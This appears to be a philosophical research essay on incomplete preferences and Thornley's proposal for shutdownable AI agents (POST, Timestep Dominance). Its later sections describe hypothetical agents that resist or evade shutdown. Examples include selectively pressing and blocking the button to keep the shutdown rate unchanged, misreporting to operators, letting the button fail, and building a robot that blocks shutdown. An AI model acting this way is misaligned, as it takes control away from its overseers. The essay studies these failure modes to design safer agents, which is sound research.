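Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance, as Ralf Bader did in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Under this principle, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to bring something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The bonus box meets both conditions. Francis and Gustafsson reject Statewise Maximality, which is much the same as Never Worse.

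They first consider an argument from full information. The buyer knows that if she could see into both boxes, she wouldn't prefer the contents of the bonus box. According to the argument, she may therefore lack a preference now, in deference to her better-informed self. But suppose one gamble gives A-plus on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. She knows her informed self won't be indifferent between them, yet she should be indifferent now. So she can't always adopt the attitudes she knows she would have with full information, and a defender of the argument needs to explain why she may do so when the attitude is a lack of preference.

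Another argument for Statewise Maximality is that gambles matter only for the final outcomes they bring. One way to apply this idea is to ignore any state in which the agent has no preference between the outcomes. But then the agent should prefer a gamble that does better in one state and no worse in any other, and Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
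|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A-plus | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A-plus | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A-plus |

The buyer would prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 because of state 1, gamble 2 to gamble 3 because of state 2, and gamble 3 to gamble 1 because of state 3. Yet all three give her the same chances of the same homes.

Francis and Gustafsson think she should instead look at what makes each outcome attractive. The plain box offers quiet on heads and company on tails, and the bonus box offers the reverse. These advantages cancel out, which leaves the €500. Their own example uses careers in law and poetry and a one-dollar raise.

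They then argue directly for taking the bonus box, assuming transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, by which an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both give the same outcome. They call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it doesn't care whether it gets X on heads and Y on tails or the reverse.

Let C be a damp basement that is worse than A and B in every respect the buyer cares about. Francis and Gustafsson assume that she is coin-flip indifferent between A and C, and between B and C, because neither pair involves a gap. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

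| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | C | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | C |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only by a swap of A and C. The Sure-Thing Principle lets the buyer ignore state 2, so she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between gambles 2 and 3, which swap B and C, and between gambles 3 and 4, which swap A and C. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give C in state 3, so she can ignore that state, which leaves only a swap of A and B. She is therefore coin-flip indifferent between A and B, even though she has a gap between them.

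She is indifferent between the plain box and a box that holds B on heads and A on tails. The bonus box is better than that box in both states, so by transitivity she prefers the bonus box to the plain box.

One objection is that assuming coin-flip indifference between A and C comes close to assuming Stochastic Dominance itself. Francis and Gustafsson reply that their assumption covers only cases without gaps, and that rejecting it would mean giving up nearly all reasoning from probabilities.

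But the buyer could accept the assumption and still reason state by state if she gave up the transitivity of indifference. She could then be indifferent between each gamble in the table and the next, but have neither a preference nor indifference between the first and the last. Doody reaches a similar point with a pair of buttons. Pressing one moves prize A from tails to heads, and pressing the other moves prize B from heads to tails, so pressing both again swaps A and B. If the agent is indifferent about each press, transitivity makes it indifferent between pressing both and pressing neither. Doody concludes that people who reason state by state should reject transitivity, though he notes that this could leave them open to money pumps.

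### Paying for a box that will probably be worse

Comparing lotteries has an awkward consequence of its own. In an example adapted from Doody, the buyer can pay €60 for the bonus box or roll a die for free. If she rolls a one, she gets the plain box; otherwise, she gets the bonus box.

| | Heads, one | Heads, two to six | Tails, one | Tails, two to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Flat, €440 off | Flat, €440 off | Cottage, €440 off | Cottage, €440 off |
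| Roll | Cottage, full price | Flat, €500 off | Flat, full price | Cottage, €500 off |

Five times out of six, rolling gets her the same home for €60 less. Otherwise she gets a home she can't rank against the one she would have got by paying. So rolling never turns out worse and will probably turn out better. Both options give her an even chance of the cottage or the flat. Yet if she values every euro equally and compares average scores, she must pay, because her average discount is €440 if she pays and about €417 if she rolls.

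Stochastic Dominance alone doesn't require her to pay, because only rolling gives her any chance of the full discount. Stronger rules, such as comparing averages, do require it. Doody also derives the requirement from dominance, transitivity and a principle about balancing gains against losses. This principle applies only when the agent can compare the two outcomes within each state, so it avoids the comparisons across states that critics of Neutrality dislike.

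Doody thinks the most promising responses are to accept that the buyer must pay or to give up transitivity. He doesn't conclude that she should complete her preferences. He doubts that people could resolve all their ambivalence, or that they should try.

### When no outcome is better

*Negative Dominance*, a weaker principle than Statewise Maximality, avoids the conflict over the two boxes. It allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if the agent prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes need not occur in the same state. The buyer can therefore prefer the bonus box, because it might contain A-plus and the plain box might contain A.

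In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Harvey Lederman shows that this principle still conflicts with independence, the rule that mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes how they compare. His example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no fixed exchange rate between them. Here (4,−2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer can't rank (4,−2) or (−2,4) against keeping what he has, (0,0). But an even chance of (4,−2) or (−2,4) gives him one more apple and one more orange on average.

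It might seem that he could simply refuse to value gambles by their averages. Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if he does so only for gambles that vary in one kind of fruit:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good to him as (0,0), and so is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a gamble that makes these four changes equally likely is also as good as (0,0).
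3. Now add four oranges to the outcome in which he loses apples, and four apples to the outcome in which he loses oranges. By independence, the improved gamble is better than (0,0). Its outcomes are (4,0), (−4,4), (0,4) and (4,−4).
4. The outcomes (0,4) and (−4,4) differ only in apples, so an even chance of them is as good as (−2,4). Likewise, an even chance of (4,0) and (4,−4) is as good as (4,−2).
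5. By independence, an even chance of (−2,4) or (4,−2) is therefore better than (0,0).

The consumer prefers neither outcome of this last gamble to (0,0), so he has violated Negative Dominance. The result holds even if he accepts some trades between fruits at a good enough rate, as long as he has gaps in both directions. Lederman also proves versions for people who dislike risk or value each extra apple less than the one before.

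Lederman explores keeping Negative Dominance and weakening independence. In his theory, the consumer values a gamble at its average only if he can compare all its possible outcomes with one another. He can compare (4,4) with (−2,−2), so he prefers an even chance of either to (0,0). An even chance of (4,−2) or (−2,4) has the same average, but he can't compare those two outcomes, so he need not prefer it to (0,0).

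This theory also includes Stochastic Dominance, in a version that Lederman takes from Russell. The usual definition gives the wrong result when preferences have gaps. For example, suppose one gamble gives a 70% chance of (2,2) and a 30% chance of (0,0), and another gives a one-third chance each of (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2). The first dominates under the usual definition, although it has a 30% chance of something worse than any outcome of the second. The corrected definition divides both gambles into slices of equal probability and pairs each slice of one with a slice of the other. One gamble dominates only if some pairing makes each of its slices at least as good as its partner, and at least one slice better. The bonus box also passes this test, since A-plus pairs with A and B-plus with B.

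Lederman proves that Negative Dominance, this version of Stochastic Dominance and his rule about averages are consistent, even if the consumer has a preferential gap wherever one option has more apples and the other more oranges. One drawback is that the theory violates independence, since two gambles can each be as good as (0,0) while an even mixture of them is not. Lederman says the usual explanations for violating independence don't seem to apply. He takes his results to show that we must give up independence, Negative Dominance or incomplete preferences.

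Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values salary and holiday linearly would presumably take the first job, even if they don't prefer it to either possible outcome of the gamble. Francis and Gustafsson think Negative Dominance reflects an "overall-ranking fetish", because it depends on whether outcomes are preferred overall and not on what makes them attractive.

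The buyer's use of average scores also violates Negative Dominance, because it makes her prefer a coin toss between a cottage and a flat to a terraced house, even though she can't rank the house against either one. If she followed Lederman's theory, the toss would no longer rule out the house. She would then lose one reason to fit all her choices to a single set of weights, though she would still have to avoid plans whose certain results are worse on both scores.

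### An argument that the gaps must close

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps themselves. Their subject is which outcomes are better, rather than which an agent prefers. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, even if the artist's life gets slightly better. A coin will decide the lives of two people, under one of two lotteries:

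| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lottery | First person artist, second banker | First person banker, second artist |
| Matched lottery | Both slightly better-off artists | Both bankers |

The mixed lottery always produces one artist and one banker, while the matched lottery produces either two artists or two bankers. If the lives are incomparable, one of each also seems incomparable with two of either. No possible outcome of the matched lottery is then better than any possible outcome of the mixed one, so by Negative Dominance the matched lottery isn't better.

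But each person has an even chance of either career under both lotteries, and the matched lottery offers a better version of the artist's life, so it gives both people better prospects. By a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, a lottery is better overall if it improves some people's prospects in this way and worsens nobody's. The two principles contradict each other if the lives are incomparable, so anyone who accepts both principles and the background assumptions must accept that the lives can be compared.

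Tarsney and colleagues consider both principles open to dispute. They think that people who want to keep the gaps would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, particularly if they regard a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. Those people would also have to reject the state-by-state principle, because it implies Negative Dominance.

The argument doesn't automatically apply to a single agent, because Personal Good concerns what is owed to separate people. But the buyer could face a similar choice if she were getting two holiday homes and valued them separately. One cottage and one flat would give her a total of (10,10). An even chance of two discounted cottages, (22,2), or two flats at full price, (0,20), would average (11,11). If she compares averages, she prefers the gamble, although she can't rank either of its outcomes against the sure pair. This preference violates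 Negative Dominance, but it doesn't require her to rank cottages against flats.

### What happens to the gap between A and B

Some of these papers rank lotteries that might have seemed unrankable, others show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must give up a principle, and one argues that the gaps between certain outcomes must close.

| Work | Are some such lotteries comparable? | Must a principle go? | Must gaps between sure outcomes close? |
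|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Yes, the bonus box is better | The state-by-state principle | No |
| *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* | Yes, by Stochastic Dominance | The state-by-state principle | No |
| Francis and Gustafsson | Yes, by Stochastic Dominance | Statewise Maximality and Negative Dominance | Not argued here |
| Doody | Depends on which principle goes | Yes, in both of his results | No |
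| Lederman | Yes, by Stochastic Dominance | Independence or Negative Dominance, if gaps stay | One possible response |
| Tarsney and colleagues | Disputed in their example | Negative Dominance or Personal Good, if gaps stay | Yes, if both principles hold |

Francis and Gustafsson doubt that incomplete preferences are rational, but their argument about the boxes shows only what follows if such preferences are. If the argument is right, the buyer should prefer one box to the other, but she need not have a preference between the cottage and the flat. Similarly, Timestep Dominance ranks some lotteries over runs of different lengths but leaves many of the runs themselves unranked.

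Sound rules for lotteries don't require complete preferences unless they must include both Negative Dominance and something like independence or Personal Good. An agent that compares lotteries by their averages on several utility functions can have incomplete preferences and still satisfy transitivity, independence and Stochastic Dominance. Lederman's theory also allows incomplete preferences, but it weakens independence. Anyone arguing for completeness has to claim that both approaches leave out something an agent can't reasonably do without, and the authors disagree about what that would be.

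Comparing lotteries can still make trammelling more likely, because it makes more options count as better than others. Suppose the buyer can't rank cottage A against the bonus box, and she chooses the cottage. She then learns that she could exchange it for the plain box. She can't rank the plain box against the cottage either, but it is worse than the bonus box she turned down. Global-DSM, Petersen's rule for unforeseen options, therefore requires her to refuse the exchange. If she reasoned state by state, she would have no preference between the boxes and could still make the exchange.

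## Are preference gaps over trajectory length protected from trammelling?

Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on an artificial agent having preference gaps between shorter and longer runs. If the agent filled those gaps, it might start to interfere with its own shutdown button, whereas the buyer who fills her gap between cottages and flats at worst ends up with a home she might not otherwise have picked. The proposal therefore requires that the gaps persist as the agent makes choices, or at least that filling them does no harm.

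### Why good shutdown behaviour reveals a gap

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth imagines an agent with a shutdown button. Until someone presses the button, the agent should pursue one goal, such as making money. Once someone presses it, the agent should switch to another goal, presumably shutting down itself and all its tools. The people in charge should decide which goal it pursues. But an agent that cares only about money will earn less if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to stop them.

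Wentworth asks what an observer could infer from an agent that behaved as its designers wanted. Suppose nobody presses the button in outcomes A1 and A2, someone presses it in outcome B, and the agent earns more in A2 than in A1. A useful agent will pay to get A2 instead of A1. An agent that leaves the button alone won't pay to move from A1 or A2 to B, or from B to A1 or A2.

No complete ranking fits this behaviour, just as none fitted the buyer's refusals to pay to change her odds. If A1 and A2 both tied with B, they would also tie with each other, but the agent pays to get A2 instead of A1. So if its preferences are transitive and the offers cover enough cases, it must have a preference gap between B and each of A1 and A2.

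Thornley gives a similar proof in *The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose an agent could earn $1, $2, $3 or $4 in a long run, and prefers to earn more. If its preferences are complete, it can be indifferent between any given short run and at most one of these long runs. So it will prefer some long runs to the short one, which can give it a reason to delay shutdown, or prefer the short run to some long ones, which can give it a reason to hasten shutdown.

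### Pressing the button in some cases and blocking it in others

Wentworth fears that an agent with these gaps would still interfere, much as John and David agreed to pass through anchovy on the way to pepperoni. The agent could commit in advance to pressing the button in some cases that would have ended in A1, and to blocking it in some cases that would have ended in B. With the right probabilities, it could replace some A1 outcomes with A2 without changing the chance of B.

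A commenter put numbers on the trade, writing A-minus for the worse unpressed outcome and A-plus for the better one. The agent starts with a 10% chance of A-plus, a 40% chance of A-minus and a 50% chance of B. It ends with 40% A-plus, 10% A-minus and 50% B. In a hundred runs, it could get there like this:

| | A-plus | A-minus | B (button pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never interferes | 10 | 40 | 50 |
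| It presses the button in 30 of the A-minus runs | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| It also blocks the button in 30 of the original B runs, and gets A-plus | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The agent prefers this result, because it has exchanged 30 A-minus runs for 30 A-plus runs without having to rank either against B.

Another commenter asked why anyone should mind if the button ends up pressed just as often. The reply was that people want the button so that they can choose when to press it. Without interference, the operators press it in 50 of 100 runs. After the trade, the agent has stopped them in 30 of the runs where they wanted a shutdown and has shut itself down in 30 where they didn't, so they get what they chose in only 40 runs. A button that worked by the toss of a fair coin would match their choice in about 50.

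An overseer who only counted shutdowns would miss all this. One commenter had suggested reading the agent's reasoning, if the tools were good enough, to see whether it treated a lower chance of shutdown as an advantage. The commenter had to widen this test when somebody raised this trade, because the agent making it is trying to keep the chance of shutdown fixed. Wentworth suspected that causation was what mattered, and wanted an agent that doesn't cause switches between outcomes where the button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't, even if both remain as frequent as before.

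### POST and Timestep Dominance

A *trajectory* is, roughly, one possible life of an agent, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Never shutting down counts as a separate length. The first part of Thornley's proposal is the principle Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different lengths. If such an agent's goal is to make money, it prefers earning $2 in ten steps to earning $1 in ten steps, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step run, however much it earns in either.

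These gaps are wider than the buyer's, since she might take the cottage at once if the seller halved its price. Under POST, no improvement is large enough to make the agent prefer a run of one length to a run of another. Thornley accepts that people's gaps usually have limits, but sees no reason to think there is a maximum size for a gap.

POST applies only to trajectories, and an agent can seldom be sure which trajectory an action will lead to. Thornley therefore adds Timestep Dominance, which compares lotteries separately for each time at which shutdown might come. Lottery X timestep-dominates lottery Y if and only if

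- given shutdown at any particular timestep, X has at least as high an expected total utility as Y, and
- given shutdown at some timestep, X has a higher expected total utility than Y.

The agent must strictly prefer X to Y whenever X timestep-dominates Y. Timestep dominance also requires both lotteries to give positive probability to the same shutdown times, because otherwise the agent would have to compare their results conditional on a shutdown time that one of them rules out.

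Timestep Dominance allows such an agent to give up something now to gain more later, although a commenter objected that it could never do so. Suppose one action earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while another earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. The first action is better if shutdown comes after one step, and the second is better if it comes after two. Neither dominates, so the agent is free to choose the second.

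To train an agent to satisfy POST, Thornley would give it the same choice several times and lower its reward whenever it repeated a trajectory length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random. Thornley (2025) reports in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that this method worked on simple agents. To train for Timestep Dominance, he would lower the agent's reward whenever it chose a dominated lottery.

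Thornley expects training to also make such an agent refuse to pay, as Wentworth wanted. For example, an agent that fetches coffee may pick at random between two identical cups. If it bribes the barista to raise its chance of getting the left cup from 50% to 90%, it wastes its user's money, and training will discourage that. An agent that learns the general lesson won't pay to change its chances of getting things it would choose between at random. This is a prediction about how training generalises, and it could be wrong.

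### Leaving the button or blocking it

In Thornley's main example, an agent can leave its button alone or block it. He writes (1, 2, shutdown) for a trajectory in which the agent gets 1 unit of utility at the first step and 2 at the second, then shuts down.

| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Runs for one step | (1, shutdown), chance 0.9 | (0, shutdown), chance 0.1 |
| Runs for two steps | (1, 2, shutdown), chance 0.1 | (0, 2, shutdown), chance 0.9 |
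| Total utility if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Total utility if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected total utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Blocking the button reduces the agent's utility by 1 at the first step, but makes a second step much more likely. An agent that maximised expected total utility would block the button, because blocking gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while leaving it alone gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2. It strictly prefers to leave the button alone, because that gives more utility in both comparisons.

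This reasoning resembles a well-known mistake. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a broken one, you'll wish you had kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a broken windscreen much less likely. Thornley replies that the reasoning for keeping the $10 fails only because you would rather lose $10 than have a broken windscreen. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between (0, 2, shutdown) and (1, shutdown), so it has nothing to gain by changing the odds of each.

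POST and the lesson of the coffee cups together also imply a preference for Leave. Leave is a gamble between a one-step run and a two-step run, and by POST the agent has no preference between them. Block makes the result worse at each length in exchange for a change in their odds, which the agent doesn't care about. In the 2025 paper, Thornley generalises this proof and renames Timestep Dominance "Neutrality".

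He expects nearly all resistance to shutdown to look like Block, because the agent can't use the time, energy or computing power it puts into the button to pursue its goals. The comparison fails if interference uses no resources, or if it improves the results at some trajectory length, as the 10/40/50 trade does.

### The argument from sublotteries

Thornley replied to the trammelling worry in a comment on *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. He argued that trammelling turns gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse the preferences an agent already has. An agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance already strictly prefers Leave to Block, so there is no gap between them for trammelling to turn into a preference.

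The agent has a preference gap between (1, shutdown), the likely result of Leave, and (0, 2, shutdown), the likely result of Block. If its past choices turned that gap into a preference for the longer trajectory, trammelling might still indirectly lead the agent to want to block the button.

Thornley answers this with the notion of a *sublottery*, the lottery that remains after removing some of the possible trajectories and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The trajectory (1, shutdown) is a sublottery of Leave, and (0, 2, shutdown) is a sublottery of Block. To fill the gap between these two sublotteries, the agent would first have to face a choice between them, and then a choice between Leave and Block. It would give (1, 2, shutdown) a probability of zero in the first choice and 0.1 in the second.

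According to Thornley, a competent agent won't raise a probability from zero, because doing so breaks two rules. Under *Conditionalisation*, an agent that learns some evidence sets its new probability for a hypothesis to its old probability for the hypothesis and the evidence together, divided by its old probability for the evidence. If the hypothesis had a probability of zero, its new probability is also zero, whatever the evidence. Under *Regularity*, the agent gives a probability of zero only to contradictions, so it should never have ruled out the longer run.

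### Can trammelling reverse a preference?

The claim that trammelling doesn't reverse preferences holds up well under the choice rules discussed earlier. Under Petersen's Global-DSM, an agent may never choose an option if it strictly prefers another that is available now. The agent therefore may not choose Block whenever Leave is available, whatever it has done before.

Thornley's own policy, under which an agent refuses anything worse than an option it has turned down, gives almost the same protection. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the policy never rules out Leave without also ruling out Block. It rules out Leave only if the agent has turned down something better than Leave, and that option would also be better than Block.

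On either rule, then, the strict preference for Leave is enough without the point about zero probabilities. A deeper change in the agent's preferences would matter, though, because Thornley's answer to the windscreen example depends on the agent not caring how long it runs. If its past choices gave it a preference for longer runs, it would have the same reason to block the button as the driver has to pay the $10.

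Functional completing alone would not be enough for the agent to choose Block. The agent would have to give something up to make (0, 2, shutdown) more likely, as well as reliably choosing it over (1, shutdown).

### Must the agent face the trajectories on their own?

In her trades, Rosa closed the gap between cottage A1 and flat B1 by turning down A2, a third option that was better than A1. So Thornley's assumption that an agent can close a gap only by choosing between its two sides isn't quite right. An agent might, like Rosa, close the gap between (1, shutdown) and (0, 2, shutdown) by turning down something better than (1, shutdown).

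A principle from the 2025 paper rules this out. It extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. Any lottery the agent prefers to (1, shutdown) must then be certain to last one step. An agent that turned down such a lottery must therefore again have faced an option whose length was certain.

Thornley thinks designers could train for this principle directly, but he also derives it from POST and three other conditions, including Negative Dominance. If two lotteries share no possible trajectory length, POST rules out any preference between an outcome of one and an outcome of the other, so Negative Dominance rules out a preference between the lotteries. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, so they would reject this step.

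Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder. Suppose three states are equally likely, and the agent wants to make money:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 in one step | $3 in one step | $3 in one step |
| 2 | $2 in one step | $2 in one step | $5 in two steps |
| 3 | $1 in one step | $4 in two steps | $4 in two steps |
| 4 | $3 in two steps | $3 in two steps | $3 in two steps |
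| 5 | $5 in one step | $2 in two steps | $2 in two steps |
| 6 | $4 in one step | $4 in one step | $1 in two steps |

Gamble 1 does better than gamble 2 in two states, and the agent can't compare their results in the third. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the same way, and so on down to gamble 6, which beats gamble 1. If the agent preferred the first gamble in each of these pairs, its preferences would form a circle. Thornley's other two conditions rule out such circles. They also require that if the agent ranks any lotteries with partly shared lengths, it ranks clear cases like these. So the agent ranks no lotteries with partly shared lengths.

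### Will an agent ever be certain how long it will run?

Thornley's case against zero probabilities is strongest for trajectory lengths. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero, and updated by Conditionalisation, would go on ruling that length out even if God told it that its run would have that length. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if its run had that length and gain nothing if it didn't. Thornley concludes that such an agent wouldn't be competent.

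The argument requires only that the agent give every length some probability, however small, whichever action it takes. This is much weaker than full Regularity. If the agent is certain that leaving the button alone gives (1, shutdown) and blocking it gives (0, 2, shutdown), it has a preference gap between the two actions. If each action also has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the other length, with the same utilities as before, leaving the button alone is better at both lengths. The agent then strictly prefers to leave it alone and has no gap to fill.

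The order of events matters too. Agents often move from a whole lottery to part of it. For instance, an agent that survives its first step learns that its run will not end there, and drops the shorter trajectories from the lottery. Thornley's argument rules out only the opposite order, in which the agent starts with part of a lottery and later faces the whole lottery.

Awareness growth could produce that order without breaking either rule. An agent conditionalises by revising probabilities it already has, and it has none for a trajectory it has never thought of. It could also satisfy Regularity for every possibility it has considered. Thornley's argument therefore doesn't cover awareness growth. Most discoveries would still be harmless. For example, an agent that learns of a new way to make money learns something about what it could earn in a run of a given length. The problem would arise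 only if the agent discovered a length it had overlooked.

Suppose an agent doesn't know that it has a shutdown button, and believes that one task always lasts one step and another always lasts two. It turns down (2, shutdown) for (0, 2, shutdown), so under Thornley's policy it must refuse (1, shutdown) from then on. Then it learns about the button and must choose between Leave and Block. Its earlier refusal doesn't rule out Leave, because the agent has no preference between (2, shutdown), which is certain to last one step, and Leave, which might last two. The agent still strictly prefers Leave to Block. It would block the button only if the earlier choice had given it a general preference for longer trajectories.

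Training followed by deployment is a more ordinary case of the same order. To instil POST, designers would first give the agent choices between trajectories of known, different lengths. Once deployed, it would face lotteries. Thornley's method gives some protection, because the agent can't remember which lengths it turned down and loses reward if it keeps choosing the same one. But the agent keeps the dispositions it learns, so if training left it slightly biased towards longer trajectories, erasing its memories wouldn't remove the bias.

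### Gaps that can still close

Thornley's argument protects only the agent's preference for a lottery that timestep-dominates another. Awareness growth can still close some preference gaps between lotteries when neither dominates.

An agent may choose one such lottery, B, over a better version of another, A. If it later discovers A, Global-DSM makes it refuse A and keep B. If B also makes a late shutdown more likely than A does, an observer will see the agent reliably choosing the action that keeps it running.

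The agent hasn't violated Timestep Dominance, since the lottery it keeps is better at some trajectory length. It also hasn't given anything up just to run for longer. But because of its history, it can no longer choose the other lottery, which would disappoint operators who hoped it sometimes would.

### What became of the argument

Thornley described his comment as "all new thinking" and wasn't yet confident that he had got things right. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) refers readers to the comment without repeating the argument. It also concedes that agents with gaps "get trammelled to some extent", and that after a wide enough variety of choices they will behave as if their preferences were complete. That concession may go too far, because Petersen's theorems imply that an agent that follows Global-DSM stays free to choose among the best trajectories of each length, provided there is a best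 one.

The 2024 paper suggests instead that Timestep Dominance itself might stop an agent from filling its preference gaps. Changing its preferences would use up some of the agent's resources, and so worsen its results at some trajectory length. A preference between different lengths wouldn't improve its results at any particular length, so keeping the gaps would timestep-dominate filling them. Thornley presents this as a possibility worth exploring.

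This reply works best against an agent that deliberately rewrites its preferences. It applies less to gradual trammelling, in which the agent makes no sacrifice and gaps close as a side effect of the options it turns down. The reply also assumes that filling the gaps would bring no gain at any trajectory length. But in the 10/40/50 trade, the commitment to press and block the button does bring a gain, because it raises the chance of A-plus when the button is unpressed from 20% to 80%.

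The 2025 paper uses the premises about zero probabilities to answer a different objection, that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths might also choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent, once deployed, will never face a direct choice between lengths, because each action will leave every length possible. The agent will therefore be choosing between lotteries with the same possible lengths, so Timestep Dominance will apply. He still relies on resolute choice to answer money pumps.

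By then he had also changed his view of where the gaps lie. Some further conditions lead to a stronger principle called Neutrality+, and under them the agent's preferences are complete over all the lotteries it will face in its work. Gaps remain only between options it meets in training, such as a run certain to last one step and a run certain to last two. This is compatible with Wentworth's argument, because Wentworth infers the agent's preferences between outcomes from what it gives up to make them more likely. If an agent gives something up to get A2 rather than A1, but never to change its chance of B, it still reveals a gap between B and the other two outcomes, even if it can rank every lottery it faces.

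## What could break the protection of gaps over trajectory length?

The argument that trammelling won't lead an agent to block its shutdown button depends on the premise that interfering with the button uses up resources. Thornley calls this premise *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that the agent finds at least as good at every trajectory length and better at some length. Timestep Dominance then makes the agent strictly prefer to leave the button alone. Thornley thinks the premise holds in almost all situations, but where it fails, the agent may lack this preference or even prefer to interfere with the button.

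### When interference costs nothing

A commenter on *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* described four kinds of case in which the premise might fail. An agent may have idle capacity that it can use to work on the button. If its task is to plan for the distant future, it can divert computing power from the plan, which matters only if the agent runs for long enough. It might mislead its operators, and inventing data often takes fewer resources than gathering it. Or the button might need maintenance, and letting it fail could take fewer resources than maintaining it.

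These cases affect an agent that cares only about its task in different ways:

| Case | Interfering or neglecting the button, compared with not doing so | What Timestep Dominance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | The same result at every length | The agent may do either |
| Costs that fall late | The same in short runs, worse in long ones | The agent leaves the button alone, unless interfering also improves its long runs |
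| Cheap misreporting | Better at every length | The agent misreports |
| Button that needs upkeep | Better at every length | The agent lets the button fail |

Even the case of idle capacity is a problem, because Thornley assumes that an agent chooses at random among the options to which it prefers no alternative. If the agent gave up nothing by blocking the button, it would sometimes block it.

Timestep Dominance can also work against the operators, because an agent that never gives up anything to change its chances of different trajectory lengths won't give up anything to repair its shutdown button either. Thornley's paper is about agents that allow shutdown. He distinguishes this from being *corrigible*, a stronger condition that includes repairing safety measures. Designers could still get an agent to do repairs by making it value them for their own sake, like any other part of its task.

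Thornley didn't answer the four cases in the thread, but some of the replies in Thornley's 2025 paper apply to them. Designers can make interference less attractive by requiring the agent to give up resources to interfere, or by promising to stop trading with agents they catch. They can also train the agent to dislike resisting shutdown. This dislike may be too weak and patchy to keep the agent safe alone, but it would still give the agent a reason not to resist where it had none.

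Some resistance would also be accidental. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to make paperclips builds its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It would have left the button alone if it had been elsewhere. Thornley's remedy is to have several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

That remedy does less for misreporting, since one false report could persuade the operators not to use any of the buttons. But an agent that misreports to save effort has no reason to spend extra effort on a convincing lie if all it would gain is a longer run. Thornley uses this reasoning to argue that such agents will manipulate people in low-effort, obvious ways, which would let the operators notice and shut them down. One critic doubted this, because people who try to take control of a company are often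 subtle and patient even though they aren't worried about being killed. If subtlety also helps the agent with its task, it can be worth the effort at a given trajectory length.

### Choosing which runs are long

An agent can also gain by interfering selectively. Suppose, for illustration, that circumstances are equally likely to be good or bad. A long run is worth 10 to the agent in good circumstances and 2 in bad ones, while a short run is always worth 1. Pressing the button makes the run short, and the operators press it half the time in either case.

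If the agent leaves the button alone, its long runs are worth 6 on average. Suppose it can instead block the button when circumstances are good and press it when they are bad, so that it has long runs only in good circumstances. Its long runs are then worth 10, its short runs are still worth 1, and each length is as likely as before. If doing this doesn't reduce the value of either length, Timestep Dominance makes the agent prefer it. If it reduces the value of each by 0.1, long runs are worth 9.9 instead of 6 and short runs are worth 0.9 instead of 1, so neither option dominates the other.

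The agent's results improve because it has changed which circumstances lead to long runs, and Timestep Dominance compares averages within each length. The agent is no better at its task in either kind of circumstances.

Thornley calculates results at each length in the same way and acknowledges the problem, which he calls "managing the news", a term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. In his example, an agent will earn $1 at each of its first two steps. After one result of a coin toss, it will earn nothing at the third step and then shut down. After the other, it could earn $3 at the third step, but there is an 80% chance that it will shut down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the second result comes up, lowering the chance of shutdown before the third step to 20%.

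| | Chance of the longer run | Total if the run is shorter | Average total if the run is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 60% | $2 | $2.50 |
| Free robot | 90% | $2 | $3.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | 90% | $1 | $2.33 |

Under Timestep Dominance, the agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1. The free robot also makes a longer trajectory more likely. The trade that worried Wentworth kept the overall chance of shutdown the same, but an agent that follows Timestep Dominance doesn't have to keep that chance the same, because it ignores how likely each trajectory length is.

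### Why the agent would have to bind itself

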